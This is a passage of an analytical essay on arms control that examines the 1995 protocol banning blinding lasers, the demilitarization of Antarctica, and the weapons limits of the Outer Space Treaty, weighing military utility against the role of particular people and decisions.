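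Britain and the United States worried that soldiers who accidentally blinded someone with a rangefinder would face war crimes charges. The German delegation replied that governments should worry more about their soldiers becoming victims. Informal talks held late on 3 October at Sweden's request produced a compromise. Article 2 requires states, not individual soldiers, to take "all feasible precautions" against permanently blinding people, including by training their troops.

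Article 4 defines permanent blindness as irreversible and uncorrectable loss of vision that is seriously disabling, with no prospect of recovery. Serious disability means visual acuity below 20/200 with both eyes open, so that the victim can't see at 20 feet what a person with normal sight sees at 200. John Marshall, a specialist in laser eye injuries, told the delegates that this was the wrong test because it measures blurring, as in cataracts, whereas a laser destroys patches of the retina. The delegates kept the 20/200 threshold because they wanted a clear way to establish a violation, and one delegation said its weapons designers needed it. Read literally, the test also excludes a person who loses the sight of only one eye.

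Article 3 of the protocol exempts blindness that is an "incidental or collateral effect" of legitimate military laser use, including use against optical equipment. The table shows how the four articles apply to different lasers.

| Laser or activity | Position under Protocol IV |
|---|---|
| Using or transferring a weapon designed to blind the naked eye permanently | Illegal, even if the weapon has other functions |
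| Making or storing such a weapon | Not covered |
| Rangefinder or target designator that blinds someone by accident | Legal if the state took feasible precautions |
| Dazzler that overwhelms sight for a short time | Legal unless its design purpose includes permanent blindness |
| Laser aimed at a camera or infrared sensor | Legal |
| Laser aimed at a soldier who is looking through binoculars | Disputed |
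| High-energy laser that burns drones or missiles | Legal |

The dispute about binoculars arises because a laser passes straight through them and does no damage until it reaches the eye. Doswald-Beck and Peters both argue that such an injury is direct and deliberate, and so not incidental. They are right about the word "incidental", but Articles 1 and 2 protect only "unenhanced vision", so a weapon that could blind people only through magnifying optics would not clearly break either rule, even without the exemption for incidental blinding.

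In a November 1995 memo, an Army lawyer argued that the conference had not made it illegal to blind an individual enemy soldier, only to blind soldiers en masse. After protests from Senator Patrick Leahy and Representative Lane Evans, Perry rejected this interpretation in May 1996. He added that the department would not spend money developing weapons it could not use.

### How much the ban cost

Human Rights Watch interviewed people who worked on the American programmes and concluded that the weapons had very limited military value. A laser needs a clear line to its target, and smoke and dust weaken the beam. The operator can't easily tell whether the beam hit or how far it missed. Precise guns and guided missiles could already achieve most of the same military aims by killing the enemy. In July 1995, with production about to begin, the Army was still planning what tactics to use.

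The claim that the weapon was useless came from an organization that wanted a ban, but senior Pentagon officials agreed. Perry found little support for blinding among senior officers. Jan Lodal, a deputy undersecretary of defense, said blinding was something "many people were uncomfortable with and for which there were no ascertainable military requirements."

The ease of protecting soldiers is a less convincing reason to think that states gave up little by accepting the ban. Goggles block a laser if its wavelength is known, and Army lawyers cited protective gear when they defended the weapons as humane. But some lasers can change wavelength, and the Marine Corps feared that an enemy with such a laser could stop its troops from even looking toward the enemy.

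That fear led the Marines to want a laser of their own, but it could also have led them to want nobody to have one. Soldiers who rely heavily on binoculars and sights have a lot to lose if blinding rifles become cheap. Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption* reports that participants at the ICRC's 1991 meeting expected rich countries to keep the weapons to themselves for 20 or 30 years at most. Meselson had made much the same argument about anthrax.

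The US military's spending and plans suggest that there was real demand. By some estimates, the United States had spent more than $400 million on tactical laser weapons by 1995. The Army wanted about 2,500 LCMS units at up to $100,000 each, and the Marines ranked their own laser fourteenth among the 29 kinds of equipment they most needed for close combat. The Los Angeles Times' *Army Reportedly Set to Test Secret Battlefield Laser* (1989) described plans to test Stingray, a larger laser mounted on an armoured vehicle. Two Stingrays went to the Gulf War, but nobody used them. The Roanoke Times' *Laser Gun Blinds, Is Forbidden* (1995) reported that the Special Operations Command had a blinding laser gun in its active arsenal until it withdrew the weapon in September 1995.

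Still, after 20 years no American laser weapon had gone beyond prototypes. The Army wanted the LCMS, but few people above the Army would defend it. The lasers' low military utility explains why the Pentagon's resistance collapsed so quickly once Perry looked into it, but not why he did so in the summer of 1995, since they were no less useful then than in January.

### If one participant had been missing

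Most of the detailed accounts come from people who campaigned for the ban. Doswald-Beck worked for the ICRC, Peters attended the talks for Human Rights Watch, and William Arkin, who wrote the Laser Focus World article, was a Human Rights Watch consultant. They probably saw the campaign's influence more clearly than they saw other pressures on the Pentagon.

Even allowing for that, Sweden would have been very hard to replace. It raised the issue when almost nobody else cared and secured the clause that put new protocols on the agenda. Doswald-Beck had no obvious reason to exaggerate Sweden's role at the expense of the ICRC's. Without Sweden, the delegates in Vienna would probably have discussed only landmines.

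Human Rights Watch mattered a great deal, but the result may not have depended on it. Doswald-Beck says the group's May report, the press coverage and further contacts with the ICRC prompted the high-level Pentagon study. Arkin also links the Pentagon's review to Zinni's decision in Somalia. The Pentagon might have reviewed its policy anyway, but without the report and the letter from Congress it would have had little reason to finish before the conference.

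Perry made the decision. General John Shalikashvili, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, agreed to it, so Perry did not have to overrule the country's most senior officer. But until then American policy was to oppose a protocol, and the production contract was going ahead. A defense secretary with less interest in the subject could have left both alone, and the conference would then have lacked consensus. China could have blocked the protocol too. Norinco's salesmen probably helped the ban by alarming governments a few months before the talks.

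A failure in 1995 would have been hard to repair. Delegates expected the next review conference in about five years, and the Army planned to review the LCMS for full production in early 1997. By the time states met again, American infantry might well have been carrying the weapon. American allies and rivals would then have had a reason to buy their own, and the argument that nobody needed it would have been much weaker.

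The ICRC, Human Rights Watch, Leahy and Evans were also working against landmines at the same conference, with much more public support than the laser ban had. Yet the mine talks ended in deadlock because many armies already relied on mines. Most states banned anti-personnel mines in 1997, but outside the CCW and without the United States, Russia or China. Armies didn't yet depend on blinding lasers, and military utility seems to have determined which ban was possible in Vienna. It still took Sweden's persistence and Perry's decision to turn that possibility into a treaty.

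### Compliance and the lasers of 2025 and 2026

Protocol IV entered into force on 30 July 1998. Two days earlier, Human Rights Watch warned in *HRW Questions US Laser Programs* (1998) of an "explosion" of American dazzler programmes that could be blinding lasers in disguise. The physics partly supports this fear, because a beam that only dazzles at long range can burn the retina of someone closer. More than 100 states have since joined the protocol, including the United States in 2009.

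There is no well-documented case since 1995 of an army permanently blinding enemy soldiers with a weapon built for that purpose. But Human Rights Watch went too far in 2015 when, recommending the ban on blinding lasers as a model for autonomous weapons, it wrote that nobody had ever produced such lasers or used them in armed conflict. Norinco was offering the ZM-87 for sale in 1995, and British warships carried the Laser Dazzle Sight in the early 1980s. Doswald-Beck describes the British device as the only blinding laser that anyone had deployed.

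Governments regularly accuse each other of pointing lasers at crews. In 2018 the United States complained that lasers from a Chinese base in Djibouti had caused minor eye injuries to two American airmen. The Philippines said in 2023 that a Chinese coast guard ship had temporarily blinded sailors in the South China Sea. In July 2025 Germany accused a Chinese warship of aiming a laser at a German aircraft over the Red Sea. That November Britain said a Russian ship, the *Yantar*, had directed lasers at British pilots. China denied wrongdoing in all three cases involving its forces.

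None of these incidents is clearly a breach of Protocol IV. The reported effects were minor or temporary, and an accuser would have to show that the laser's designers intended it to blind people permanently. Nobody can establish that intent from a flash of green light, and the protocol has no procedure for investigating. In 1995, delegates dropped a proposed article that would have required parties to consult each other about problems, mainly for lack of time.

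Meanwhile, lasers have become much more useful as weapons. In December 2025 Israel's armed forces received Iron Beam, a high-energy laser for shooting down rockets, mortar rounds and drones. The US Navy has fitted several destroyers with a laser that dazzles drones' sensors, and Britain has ordered its DragonFire laser for warships from 2027. These weapons are attractive because a shot costs far less than a missile. They are designed to heat machines or disrupt their sensors, and any harm to a person's eyes would normally count as incidental.

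The ban has not weakened as a result, but this is only a weak test of the structural view. The new demand is for lasers that can stop drones, which the protocol permits, and there is little sign that armies have found a new need to blind people.

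## Is it easier to keep armed forces out than to remove them? Antarctica

The Army had already ordered its first fifty blinding rifles when the Pentagon cancelled the weapon in October 1995. The twelve governments that signed the Antarctic Treaty on 1 December 1959 acted at a much earlier stage, when there was almost nothing military on the continent to remove. President Eisenhower saw the advantage of acting early. In March 1958 he pointed out that if the Soviet Union set up a base in Antarctica and stayed, the United States could remove it only by force. The minutes of the National Security Council (1958), which record his remark, are some of the best evidence of why his government wanted a treaty. They also show that his advisers saw no military use for Antarctica in the near future.

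### Rival claims and armed incidents

By the mid-1950s seven states claimed parts of Antarctica, as the historian Ryan Musto recounts in Americas Quarterly's *Argentina, Chile and the Antarctic Treaty That Eased Cold War Tensions*. Australia, France, New Zealand and Norway claimed separate sectors, but the claims of Argentina, Britain and Chile overlapped on the peninsula that stretches toward South America. The British called the peninsula Graham Land, the Chileans called it O'Higgins Land and the Argentines called it San Martín Land, according to Time's *The Antarctic Thaw Over the Ice*.

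Governments often used their navies to support these claims. Britain sent a secret naval expedition to the peninsula during the Second World War. In the southern summer of 1946–47, the US Navy sent 13 ships and about 4,700 men to Antarctica in Operation Highjump, partly to train in polar conditions and partly to strengthen a possible American claim. From 1949 Argentina, Britain and Chile promised each other every year not to send warships south of 60 degrees latitude, apart from routine visits.

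That promise did not prevent a clash at Hope Bay in February 1952, when Argentine sailors fired a machine gun over the heads of a British party that had landed to rebuild a burnt-out base. A year later, British marines pulled down an Argentine hut and a Chilean one on Deception Island and arrested two Argentines.

The United States recognized none of the claims. *One century of US policy toward Antarctica* (Muntean, 2025) traces this policy to Charles Evans Hughes, a secretary of state in the 1920s, who refused to recognize sovereignty over land that nobody could settle. In the 1950s, though, American officials secretly considered making their own claim.

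### The International Geophysical Year

The International Geophysical Year was an 18-month scientific research programme that began in July 1957 and involved 67 countries. Twelve of them worked in Antarctica, including the Soviet Union, which built several stations there. One was at the Pole of Inaccessibility, the hardest point on the continent to reach. Three of the four Soviet stations still active in late 1959 stood on land that Australia claimed.

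In May 1957 the National Security Council's staff circulated a draft policy on Antarctica, which survives in Boggs (1957), *Memorandum From the Director of the National Security Council Secretariat*. The drafters wrote that the continent's strategic importance "appears to be remote", but they proposed claiming part of it to help keep it under the control of friendly countries. They considered the question "not whether to assert a claim but when", and suggested 1 January 1959, the day after the scientific programme was due to end, because scientists and intelligence officials had warned that an earlier claim might spoil cooperation among the countries taking part. Although the programme also gave the Americans a reason to worry about the Soviet Union, they waited, and in the meantime they changed their minds about making a claim.

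### From an American claim to a treaty

The armed services still wanted a territorial claim. In January 1958 Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the Navy, complained that his service was spending a great deal at McMurdo, its main Antarctic base, which stood on land that New Zealand claimed. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at a Department of State-Joint Chiefs of Staff Meeting* (1958) records his fear that the United States was "building a house on someone else's lot".

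At the March meeting Burke spoke for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who wanted to claim territory as soon as possible and to deny the Soviet Union any say in running the continent. John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, said he had originally shared their view. He had since concluded that most of the other countries would not agree to exclude the Soviet Union, and that an American claim would immediately provoke conflicting ones. He now preferred to demilitarize the whole area, because he worried about how armed forces might use it over the next twenty years or more. When Eisenhower brought up the danger of a Soviet base, Burke said he doubted bases in Antarctica were feasible.

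Burke gave the lowest estimate of Antarctica's military value and opposed the treaty, while Dulles supported it because he thought the value might rise. Royse's rule that states restrict weapons they consider ineffective would predict the opposite. Dulles compared Antarctica to Alaska, which few people had thought useful when the United States bought it. His argument makes sense if timing matters, because the United States would lose little by staying out in 1958 and would gain a lot if the Soviet Union was still out when bases became practical. Burke's estimate also suited his side of the debate, since it made a Soviet base seem less threatening.

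Donald Quarles, the acting secretary of defense, was concerned about the cost of acting early. He did not want any agreement that the United States couldn't enforce, and he expected enforcement to be expensive. He thought the government should wait to conclude an agreement until it was ready to enforce it. Dulles replied that the expense might not arise for 25 years.

Eisenhower approved the new policy, and in his *Statement by the President Concerning Antarctica* (1958) he announced that he had invited eleven other countries, including the Soviet Union, to negotiate. If Dulles had kept to his original position, the United States might well have claimed territory in January 1959, and the Soviet Union would probably have responded with a claim of its own. These claims would have made a ban on bases much harder to negotiate, although they would not have made bases any more practical.

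### What the treaty requires

Article I of the Antarctic Treaty reserves Antarctica for peaceful purposes, which rules out military bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests. But it lets armed forces support science, so they never left, and they still transport and supply many national research programmes. The US Navy ran a nuclear reactor at McMurdo from 1962 to 1972. The reactor was defective, and the United States had to ship out more than 12,000 tons of contaminated soil.

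Article IV freezes the territorial claims. No state has to give up its claim or recognize anyone else's, but nothing a state does while the treaty is in force can strengthen or weaken a claim, and no state may make a new one. This removed much of the reason for confrontations like those at Hope Bay and Deception Island, because stationing sailors in a hut no longer improved a country's legal position.

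Article VII establishes the right to inspect, at any time, any station and any ship or aircraft that is loading or unloading in Antarctica. States must also announce their expeditions and stations in advance, along with any military personnel or equipment they plan to bring.

Eisenhower had predicted "a very tough inspection problem", and Quarles had doubted that the Soviet Union would accept the American terms. The Soviet Union did agree to these inspections, but five years later it refused to let Americans inspect its missile sites. One possible reason, based on Vaynman and Volpe's theory, is that a foreigner who visited a polar station learned almost nothing about Soviet forces at home, while a military base would have been easy to recognize on a continent with no towns or factories.

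The treaty covers everything south of 60 degrees south, but Article VI preserves all rights on the high seas, so warships and nuclear-armed submarines may still sail through the Southern Ocean. The American draft of 1957 had described the peninsula and the sea passage between it and South America as the most strategically important areas. The treaty kept military bases off the peninsula but didn't close the passage to warships, as the structural view would predict.

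### Who wanted the nuclear clause

American officials knew by 1957 that India feared someone might use Antarctica as a nuclear test site. When the treaty conference opened in Washington in October 1959, the delegations already agreed on banning nuclear weapons and weapons tests. Four days later, according to Musto, Argentina surprised them by proposing to ban all nuclear explosions because of the danger of fallout. The ban would also cover "peaceful" explosions, which some scientists hoped to use for research and large engineering works.

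The Argentine diplomats said that public opinion at home gave them no choice. The Americans suspected that some of the diplomats sided with the opposition and wanted to embarrass Argentina's president, Arturo Frondizi, who seemed to accept peaceful explosions. Argentina's proposal appealed to the other southern countries, which would have been closest to any fallout. New Zealand proposed adding a ban on dumping radioactive waste. The United States objected that peaceful explosions might one day help scientists explore the continent.

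By early November the delegates were discussing a compromise from Australia and Argentina that would have allowed non-military explosions after notice and consultation. Herman Phleger, the head of the American delegation, reported their positions in *Memorandum From the Head of the Delegation to the Conference on Antarctica*. The Soviet Union wanted a complete ban, arguing that exceptions would undermine Article I and complicate inspections, but it was also willing to have no article on the subject. Argentina and New Zealand also preferred a complete ban, though both could accept the compromise.

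The Soviet point about inspections was a good one, because an observer would have found it hard to tell a peaceful nuclear explosion from a weapons test, and a complete ban removed the need to do so.

Nuclear explosions were the last issue the conference resolved, and the dispute nearly wrecked the negotiations. The United States eventually gave in and accepted a complete ban. Musto thinks it did so partly for a propaganda victory, and partly to keep Soviet missiles out of Antarctica and stop communist China from gaining an unregulated foothold. Article V prohibits all nuclear explosions and the disposal of radioactive waste. Under the same article, if all the states entitled to attend the regular meetings join a wider agreement on nuclear energy, its rules will also apply in Antarctica.

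Argentina therefore changed an important rule against the wishes of the United States, the strongest country at the conference. This is good evidence for the contingent view, but the United States gave up only the option to carry out explosions, which it might never have used, and it had much more to lose if the whole treaty failed.

### How much the superpowers gave up

The historian Peter Beck denies that the negotiators were altruistic. He quotes the judgement that the parties "gained little" from the treaty but all stood to lose something without it. The United States and the Soviet Union didn't have to surrender any territory, since neither had made a claim, and both kept access to the whole continent. Good relations also helped. Soviet premier Nikita Khrushchev had visited the United States in September 1959, and Western delegates found the Soviet negotiators "unusually affable".

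According to *Antarctic Arms Control at 60* (Musto, 2019), the Eisenhower administration liked Antarctica's isolation because it did not want to set a precedent for arms control elsewhere. But Phleger later told Congress that the treaty was a precedent, including for the law of space. Still, the administration's original attitude suggests that it accepted inspections and a ban on bases in Antarctica because so little depended on them.

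Low military value explains the superpowers' behaviour better than the claimants'. Argentina and Britain had been willing to use force over a few huts. In 1982 they fought a war over the Falkland Islands, which ended with the surrender of an Argentine garrison on Southern Thule, less than one degree north of the treaty area. The fighting did not spread into Antarctica, and both countries remained in the treaty. Neither had much to gain by attacking the other's research stations, and because the treaty had frozen territorial claims, capturing one would not have helped the captor's legal case.

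### Prevention and removal

Musto's comparison with the Arctic supports Eisenhower's view that it is easier to keep armed forces out than to remove them. In Antarctica, the treaty preserved the existing situation. American and Russian nuclear submarines have patrolled the Arctic for decades, so a similar treaty there would require both countries to withdraw forces they rely on. They would have to agree on what each would withdraw, and each would need to check that the other had done so.

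However, the Arctic is also far more valuable than Antarctica. It includes Russian and American territory and lies on the shortest missile routes between the two countries, so both governments would have wanted forces there even if someone had proposed a treaty in 1920. Comparing the two regions therefore can't show how much of the difficulty comes from forces already in place and how much from the reasons for sending them.

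Removing armed forces can take a war, as it did in the Åland Islands in the Baltic Sea. Russia agreed to demilitarize the islands in 1856, after British and French forces had destroyed its fortress there and it had lost the Crimean War. It fortified them again during the First World War. By contrast, the United States gave up its biological weapons without outside force, because most of the responsible officials no longer wanted them. Removal is hard mainly when the owner still values what it has, so the case for acting early is strongest when a technology or place is likely to become more useful.

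### Research stations with possible military uses

Antarctica has become more useful since 1959, largely because of satellites. A satellite in polar orbit passes near the South Pole about every hour and a half, so a ground station in Antarctica can exchange data with it much more often than a station near the equator can. The same antenna can receive weather data for scientists and pictures for an intelligence agency.

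Much of the recent suspicion has concerned China. *Krill, space and the race for the seventh continent* (2026), from the OSW Centre for Eastern Studies, a Polish research institute, describes rivalry with the United States as one of China's main reasons for being in Antarctica. It finds that Chinese research facilities there play an important role in the two countries' competition in space. China opened its newest station, Qinling, near McMurdo in February 2024. American inspectors had visited the site in 2020, during construction.

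Another visit might not settle the matter, because inspectors can enter a ground station and look at the antenna but can't see who uses the data after it leaves Antarctica. The treaty's negotiators designed its inspections to find forts, missiles and troops, which are easy to distinguish from scientific equipment, unlike satellite antennas. Even if inspectors reported a breach, the accused country could block a collective response, because the treaty's regular meetings decide by consensus.

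These meetings have also been unusually secretive. *Antarctica's 'Ice Curtain' actually cracks as secretive Treaty meeting minutes released* (Walters, 2026) reports that the treaty's officials published the minutes of the 2026 Hiroshima meeting in record time that June, after Australia, the Netherlands and South Korea had pushed for more openness. *Entre consensos mínimos y tensiones globales* (Rigoz, 2026) reports both progress and tension at the meeting over conservation and scientific cooperation.

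The territorial dispute also continues. De Diego Cerezo (2026) reported in December, in *Base Esperanza, la colonia humana más austral del planeta*, that Argentina uses its Esperanza base to support its claim. The base is at Hope Bay, where Argentine sailors fired over the heads of the British in 1952. The Argentine army now runs it as a settlement where families have lived.

A dispute over minerals could put more pressure on the treaty. Its members banned mining in a 1991 protocol, and OSW's analysts think China may become interested in extraction after 2048. Neither the treaty nor the protocol expires that year, although Musto wrote that both come up for renewal then. From 2048 any state with a vote at the regular meetings can request a conference to review the protocol, and the mining ban will stay in force unless the members agree to change it.

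## Does a limit hold once the technology becomes useful? Outer space

Antarctica has gained some military value since 1959, but space has gained far more. About two dozen satellites were in orbit in 1962. By 2024 almost 10,000 were working, and armed forces now rely on them to find targets, guide weapons and pass on orders. Governments agreed to the main limits on weapons in space in 1963 and 1967, before most of this growth, so space is a better test than Antarctica of whether a ban survives when technology improves.

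The best-known limit, a ban on nuclear weapons in orbit, seems to have held, since there is no public evidence that any state has put one there. For most of the ban's history, though, few planners wanted to, because missiles on the ground could deliver nuclear weapons better. Satellites and the weapons that could attack them did become useful in war, but governments have agreed on very little about either.

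### Starfish Prime and the test ban

In late 1957, soon after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, the physicist Nicholas Christofilos proposed a defence against missiles. A nuclear explosion far above the atmosphere would release electrons, the Earth's magnetic field would trap them, and this shell of radiation might disable any warhead that flew through it. Three secret American tests in 1958 confirmed that the field trapped the electrons, as Buono recounts in *The Province of All Mankind* (2025), a history of American space diplomacy.

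On 8 July 1962 the United States detonated a much larger bomb, of 1.4 megatons, about 400 kilometres above the Pacific. This test, Starfish Prime, knocked out streetlights in Hawaii, and the trapped electrons then wore out the solar cells of passing satellites. Buono counts at least six damaged satellites, including a British one and a Soviet one, while Porteous (2025) counts eight damaged or destroyed out of 24. Telstar, which carried the first live television pictures across the Atlantic, was launched two days after the explosion and failed that November.

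One drawback of using nuclear weapons in space is that they can damage their owner's satellites as well as the enemy's. President Kennedy had another concern. In a meeting less than a month after Starfish Prime, he worried that more tests might make the Moon landing he had promised impossible, and he asked his officials which ones they could drop. The Air Force, by contrast, used what it learned from the damage to start an anti-satellite programme.

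Negotiators had spent years arguing about inspections for a nuclear test ban. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union avoided the dispute by leaving out underground tests, which were the hardest to detect. They trusted their own instruments to pick up explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and they agreed on the treaty in ten days. Their main concerns were radioactive fallout and the danger of war after the Cuban missile crisis, but Starfish Prime had given them a practical reason to include space.

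### Kennedy drops the demand for inspections

The test ban stopped explosions in space but didn't stop anyone from keeping bombs there. In the spring of 1962, Canada had proposed a separate ban on nuclear weapons in space. An American government committee recommended opposing the proposal because it didn't provide for inspections. Kennedy asked whether the committee had considered a simple declaration, with each side using its own intelligence services to check the other's compliance. The committee hadn't studied this option properly, so he told it to look again.

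The Joint Chiefs of Staff objected to a declaration because they thought orbital weapons might soon compete with missiles, and that the Soviet Union could develop them in secret while the United States held back. Kennedy overruled them on 2 October 1962. The Soviet government at first insisted that the United States also give up its foreign bases, but dropped this demand after the Cuban missile crisis. On 17 October 1963 the UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 1884, which was not legally binding but called on states not to station nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in space.

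Most American planners outside the armed forces had long thought that orbital bombs were a poor investment. In 1955 the National Security Council wrote that satellites would "always be a poor choice" for attacking targets on Earth. Three years later the defence official Donald Quarles forbade the Air Force to include orbital bombing even in its plans. A 1962 intelligence estimate judged that a Soviet orbital weapon would have little military effect in the near term, because it would be less accurate, slower to react and easier to attack than a ground-based missile.

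The Air Force, which would have operated the weapons, disagreed. The strategist Thomas Schelling also disagreed, arguing that bombs in orbit might help deter a surprise attack. Their case wasn't absurd, but nobody had shown that such weapons would be worth the cost.

In return, Kennedy also wanted the Soviet Union to accept American spy satellites, which it had long said violated its sovereignty. The CIA feared that it would try to add a ban on them to any agreement. In 1962 Kennedy's administration began arguing in public that a satellite could be military without being aggressive. By the summer of 1963 the Soviet Union had useful spy satellites of its own and had dropped its objection. Both governments could then keep the militarization they valued while giving up a form of weaponization that few of their experts wanted.

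This is largely what the structural view predicts. But in early 1962 American policy ruled out any ban without inspections, and the Soviet Union would almost certainly have refused inspections of its rockets. If Kennedy had accepted the committee's first recommendation, there would probably have been no resolution in 1963. Buono thinks that without agreed rules, rivalry might have pushed both countries towards the armed presence in space that the Air Force wanted. Orbital bombs cost so much that a large force of them would have been unlikely, but either government might have put up a few for show.

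### What Article IV forbids

In May 1966 President Johnson proposed a binding treaty. A Soviet probe had landed softly on the Moon that February, and American officials wanted to rule out territorial claims before astronauts arrived. The American draft covered only the Moon and other celestial bodies, but the Americans quickly accepted a Soviet proposal to cover the rest of space too. Secretary of State Dean Rusk wanted a treaty quickly to show that the superpowers could cooperate despite the Vietnam War. The governments signed the Outer Space Treaty on 27 January 1967, and the US Senate approved it by 88 to 0.

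Article IV contains the limits on weapons. Under its first paragraph, parties may not "place in orbit around the Earth any objects carrying nuclear weapons" or other weapons of mass destruction, install such weapons on celestial bodies, or station them in space in any other way. The paragraph does not ban nuclear missiles that pass through space on their way to a target, because they do not enter orbit. It also allows lasers, guns and non-nuclear interceptors in orbit, because none of these is a weapon of mass destruction.

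The second paragraph is stricter but covers only the Moon and other celestial bodies, which states must use exclusively for peaceful purposes. Following the Antarctic model, it forbids military bases, fortifications, manoeuvres and tests of any type of weapon, but lets military personnel do scientific work. A state may therefore test a conventional weapon in orbit but not on the Moon. India's delegation called the lack of a ban on conventional weapons "disastrous", as Buono reports, and Mongolia also protested, but the superpowers did not add one.

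The treaty lets parties visit each other's stations on the Moon, with advance notice and on a reciprocal basis, but gives them no right to inspect satellites. American negotiators had orders to abandon the talks if access to satellites became a requirement, according to The Space Review's *Bombs in orbit?*, an archival study of how officials planned to check compliance. In September 1966, the Joint Chiefs warned that the United States could not verify whether there were weapons of mass destruction in orbit. In a paper that December, government officials replied that a single bomb would not upset the strategic balance. They said a useful system would need many satellites and extensive ground support, which "would be extremely difficult to conceal".

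Vaynman and Volpe cite that paper as evidence that military and civilian spacecraft were easy to tell apart until about 1970. They also cite intelligence estimates from 1962 and 1965 that show little concern about distinguishing scientific satellites from weapons. In 1969 an American analyst found that anyone who knew the signs could usually identify a Soviet satellite from published information about its orbit and equipment.

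But according to an American memo from February 1967, a disguised bomb might be impossible to identify. The United States could expect to notice a large weapons programme but not every weapon. That was enough because a few hidden bombs would have added little to the Soviet missile force. Low military utility therefore explains part of what Vaynman and Volpe attribute to distinguishability.

### The Soviet missile that stopped short of a full orbit

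Two days before the signing ceremony, the Soviet Union completed the first fully successful flight of its fractional-orbit bombardment system. An ordinary intercontinental missile climbs 600 miles or more and would have approached the United States from the north, where American radars could detect it. The new Soviet rocket could carry a warhead into an orbit as low as 125 miles and approach from the south. A braking rocket would then bring the warhead down before it completed a full orbit. The system was better suited to a surprise attack than an ordinary missile, but it was less accurate and its warhead was less powerful.

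Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, announced the tests in November 1967 and gave three reasons why they did not break the treaty. The rockets had carried no nuclear warheads, they had not completed an orbit, and the treaty did not forbid developing a weapon. The first and third reasons are sound, but the second is weaker. An object can be in orbit before it completes a circuit, and State Department officials pointed out privately that the treaty did not apply only to full orbits.

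Johnson's administration overruled them. The State Department then said that even a test with a nuclear weapon on board would have been legal, because the treaty was aimed at weapons that stayed in orbit. The Space Review attributes this reading mainly to Johnson's need for Soviet help with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The administration also considered the weapon inferior to ordinary missiles, so it had little reason to risk a quarrel.

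The State Department had applied the treaty more strictly to an American idea that June. After a newspaper reported that the Pentagon was planning nuclear-armed missile defences in orbit, the department's lawyers concluded that keeping them there would break the treaty. The ban thus limited what the United States could legally build, even though the government interpreted it generously for the Soviet Union.

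The Soviet Union stopped testing the system in 1971 and later gave it up without ever orbiting a nuclear warhead. Buono cites a 1991 Russian military report which suggests that the programme slowed because the United States had no effective missile defences to evade. In 2018 President Vladimir Putin presented a new missile that could also take the southern route, and the United States did not accuse Russia of violating Article IV. The American interpretation from 1967 still seems to apply, and the treaty is easier to comply with because that interpretation forbids less.

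### The anti-satellite talks

In Vaynman and Volpe's framework, space technology moved around 1970 from the category with the best prospects for arms control to the one with the worst, the "dead zone". According to their case study, early satellites differed greatly from one another. Spy satellites usually flew over the poles, so that the whole Earth turned beneath them. Converting a scientific spacecraft into a spy satellite required a major redesign, because the cameras had to be held very steady.

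During the 1970s more spacecraft became able to manoeuvre and dock with each other. A craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. Some Soviet analysts feared that the American Space Shuttle might drop a nuclear bomb on Moscow. Armed forces were also using satellites for much more than nuclear warning and spying. By 1982 the CIA expected the Soviet military to depend increasingly on satellites for navigation and finding targets. Inspecting a satellite would therefore have exposed much more than it would have 20 years earlier.

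The superpowers failed three times to limit anti-satellite weapons:

- **1978–79:** President Carter wanted a ban that each side could verify, but his officials thought this would be extremely difficult because so many spacecraft could double as weapons. Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the Space Shuttle, and the Americans refused. The talks had stalled before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979.
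- **1981–82:** The Soviet Union made new proposals, including a draft treaty against all weapons in orbit. The United States rejected them, citing verification, so this episode hardly amounted to a negotiation.
- **1987–89:** American officials said that a ban would need inspections on site but would not accept the risk to their own secrets. In the same years the two governments agreed on detailed inspections for nuclear missiles.

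In a 1984 report, the Reagan administration said that a comprehensive ban was impossible to verify and that letting Soviet inspectors examine American spacecraft could reveal sensitive information. This supports Vaynman and Volpe's explanation almost point by point, but Reagan was also pursuing missile defences in space and had good reason to emphasize such obstacles. The evidence from Carter's officials is more convincing because they were seeking a ban and ran into the same problem.

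The comparison with 1967 is still flawed, because the subject of the negotiations changed along with the technology. The Outer Space Treaty banned nuclear weapons in orbit, while the later talks mainly concerned conventional weapons for attacking satellites. When India asked for a ban on conventional weapons in 1966, the superpowers refused, although Vaynman and Volpe rate the space technology of that time as easy to monitor. By the late 1970s satellites had become much more valuable targets. Military utility could therefore explain much of the failure, even without the problem of inspections.

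Gleason (2024) argues that verification in space may be more feasible than many American policymakers assume, because it depends on what a treaty covers and how far the parties trust each other, as well as on technology. For example, a ban on tests that destroy satellites would be fairly easy to check, since radar can track the debris. China destroyed one of its own weather satellites in 2007, and nothing in the Outer Space Treaty clearly forbade it. The United States, India and Russia have since destroyed satellites of their own. In 2022 the United States promised to stop such tests, and other governments followed, but no treaty requires them to keep that promise.

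Agreements about nuclear missiles gave satellites some protection. The United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with each other's means of checking compliance, which included spy satellites. In a 2010 paper hosted by the Secure World Foundation, Roger Harrison argued that these promises and the test ban had shaped the use of space far more than the Outer Space Treaty had. He may be right about the Cold War, but the promises bound only those two countries, and New START, the last nuclear treaty between them to include such a promise, expired in February 2026.

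Such protection also made more sense when satellites mostly helped prevent nuclear war. According to *Antisatellite Warfare without Nuclear Risk*, the superpowers treated the Outer Space Treaty as protecting satellites that gave early warning of an attack or helped verify agreements. Satellites now also guide conventional attacks, which gives an enemy a strong reason to shoot at them.

### Russia's reported nuclear weapon

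In February 2024 Mike Turner, who chaired the intelligence committee of the US House of Representatives, drew public attention to a secret Russian project. According to The Strategist's *A nuclear sword of Damocles in orbit*, the Biden administration responded that Russia was developing a space-based anti-satellite weapon that would violate the treaty. American officials have said the weapon would be nuclear. Putin denied any intention of putting nuclear weapons in space.

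That April the United States and Japan asked the UN Security Council to reaffirm the ban on placing nuclear weapons in orbit and to call on states not to develop them for that purpose. Thirteen of the fifteen members voted in favour and China abstained, but Russia vetoed the resolution, saying it should have covered all weapons in space. Russia's own draft failed in May, with seven votes for and seven against.

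The veto didn't release Russia from Article IV, and the resolution would have gone further than the treaty by discouraging development. Even so, it's a bad sign that Russia refused to reaffirm a rule it says it has no plans to break.

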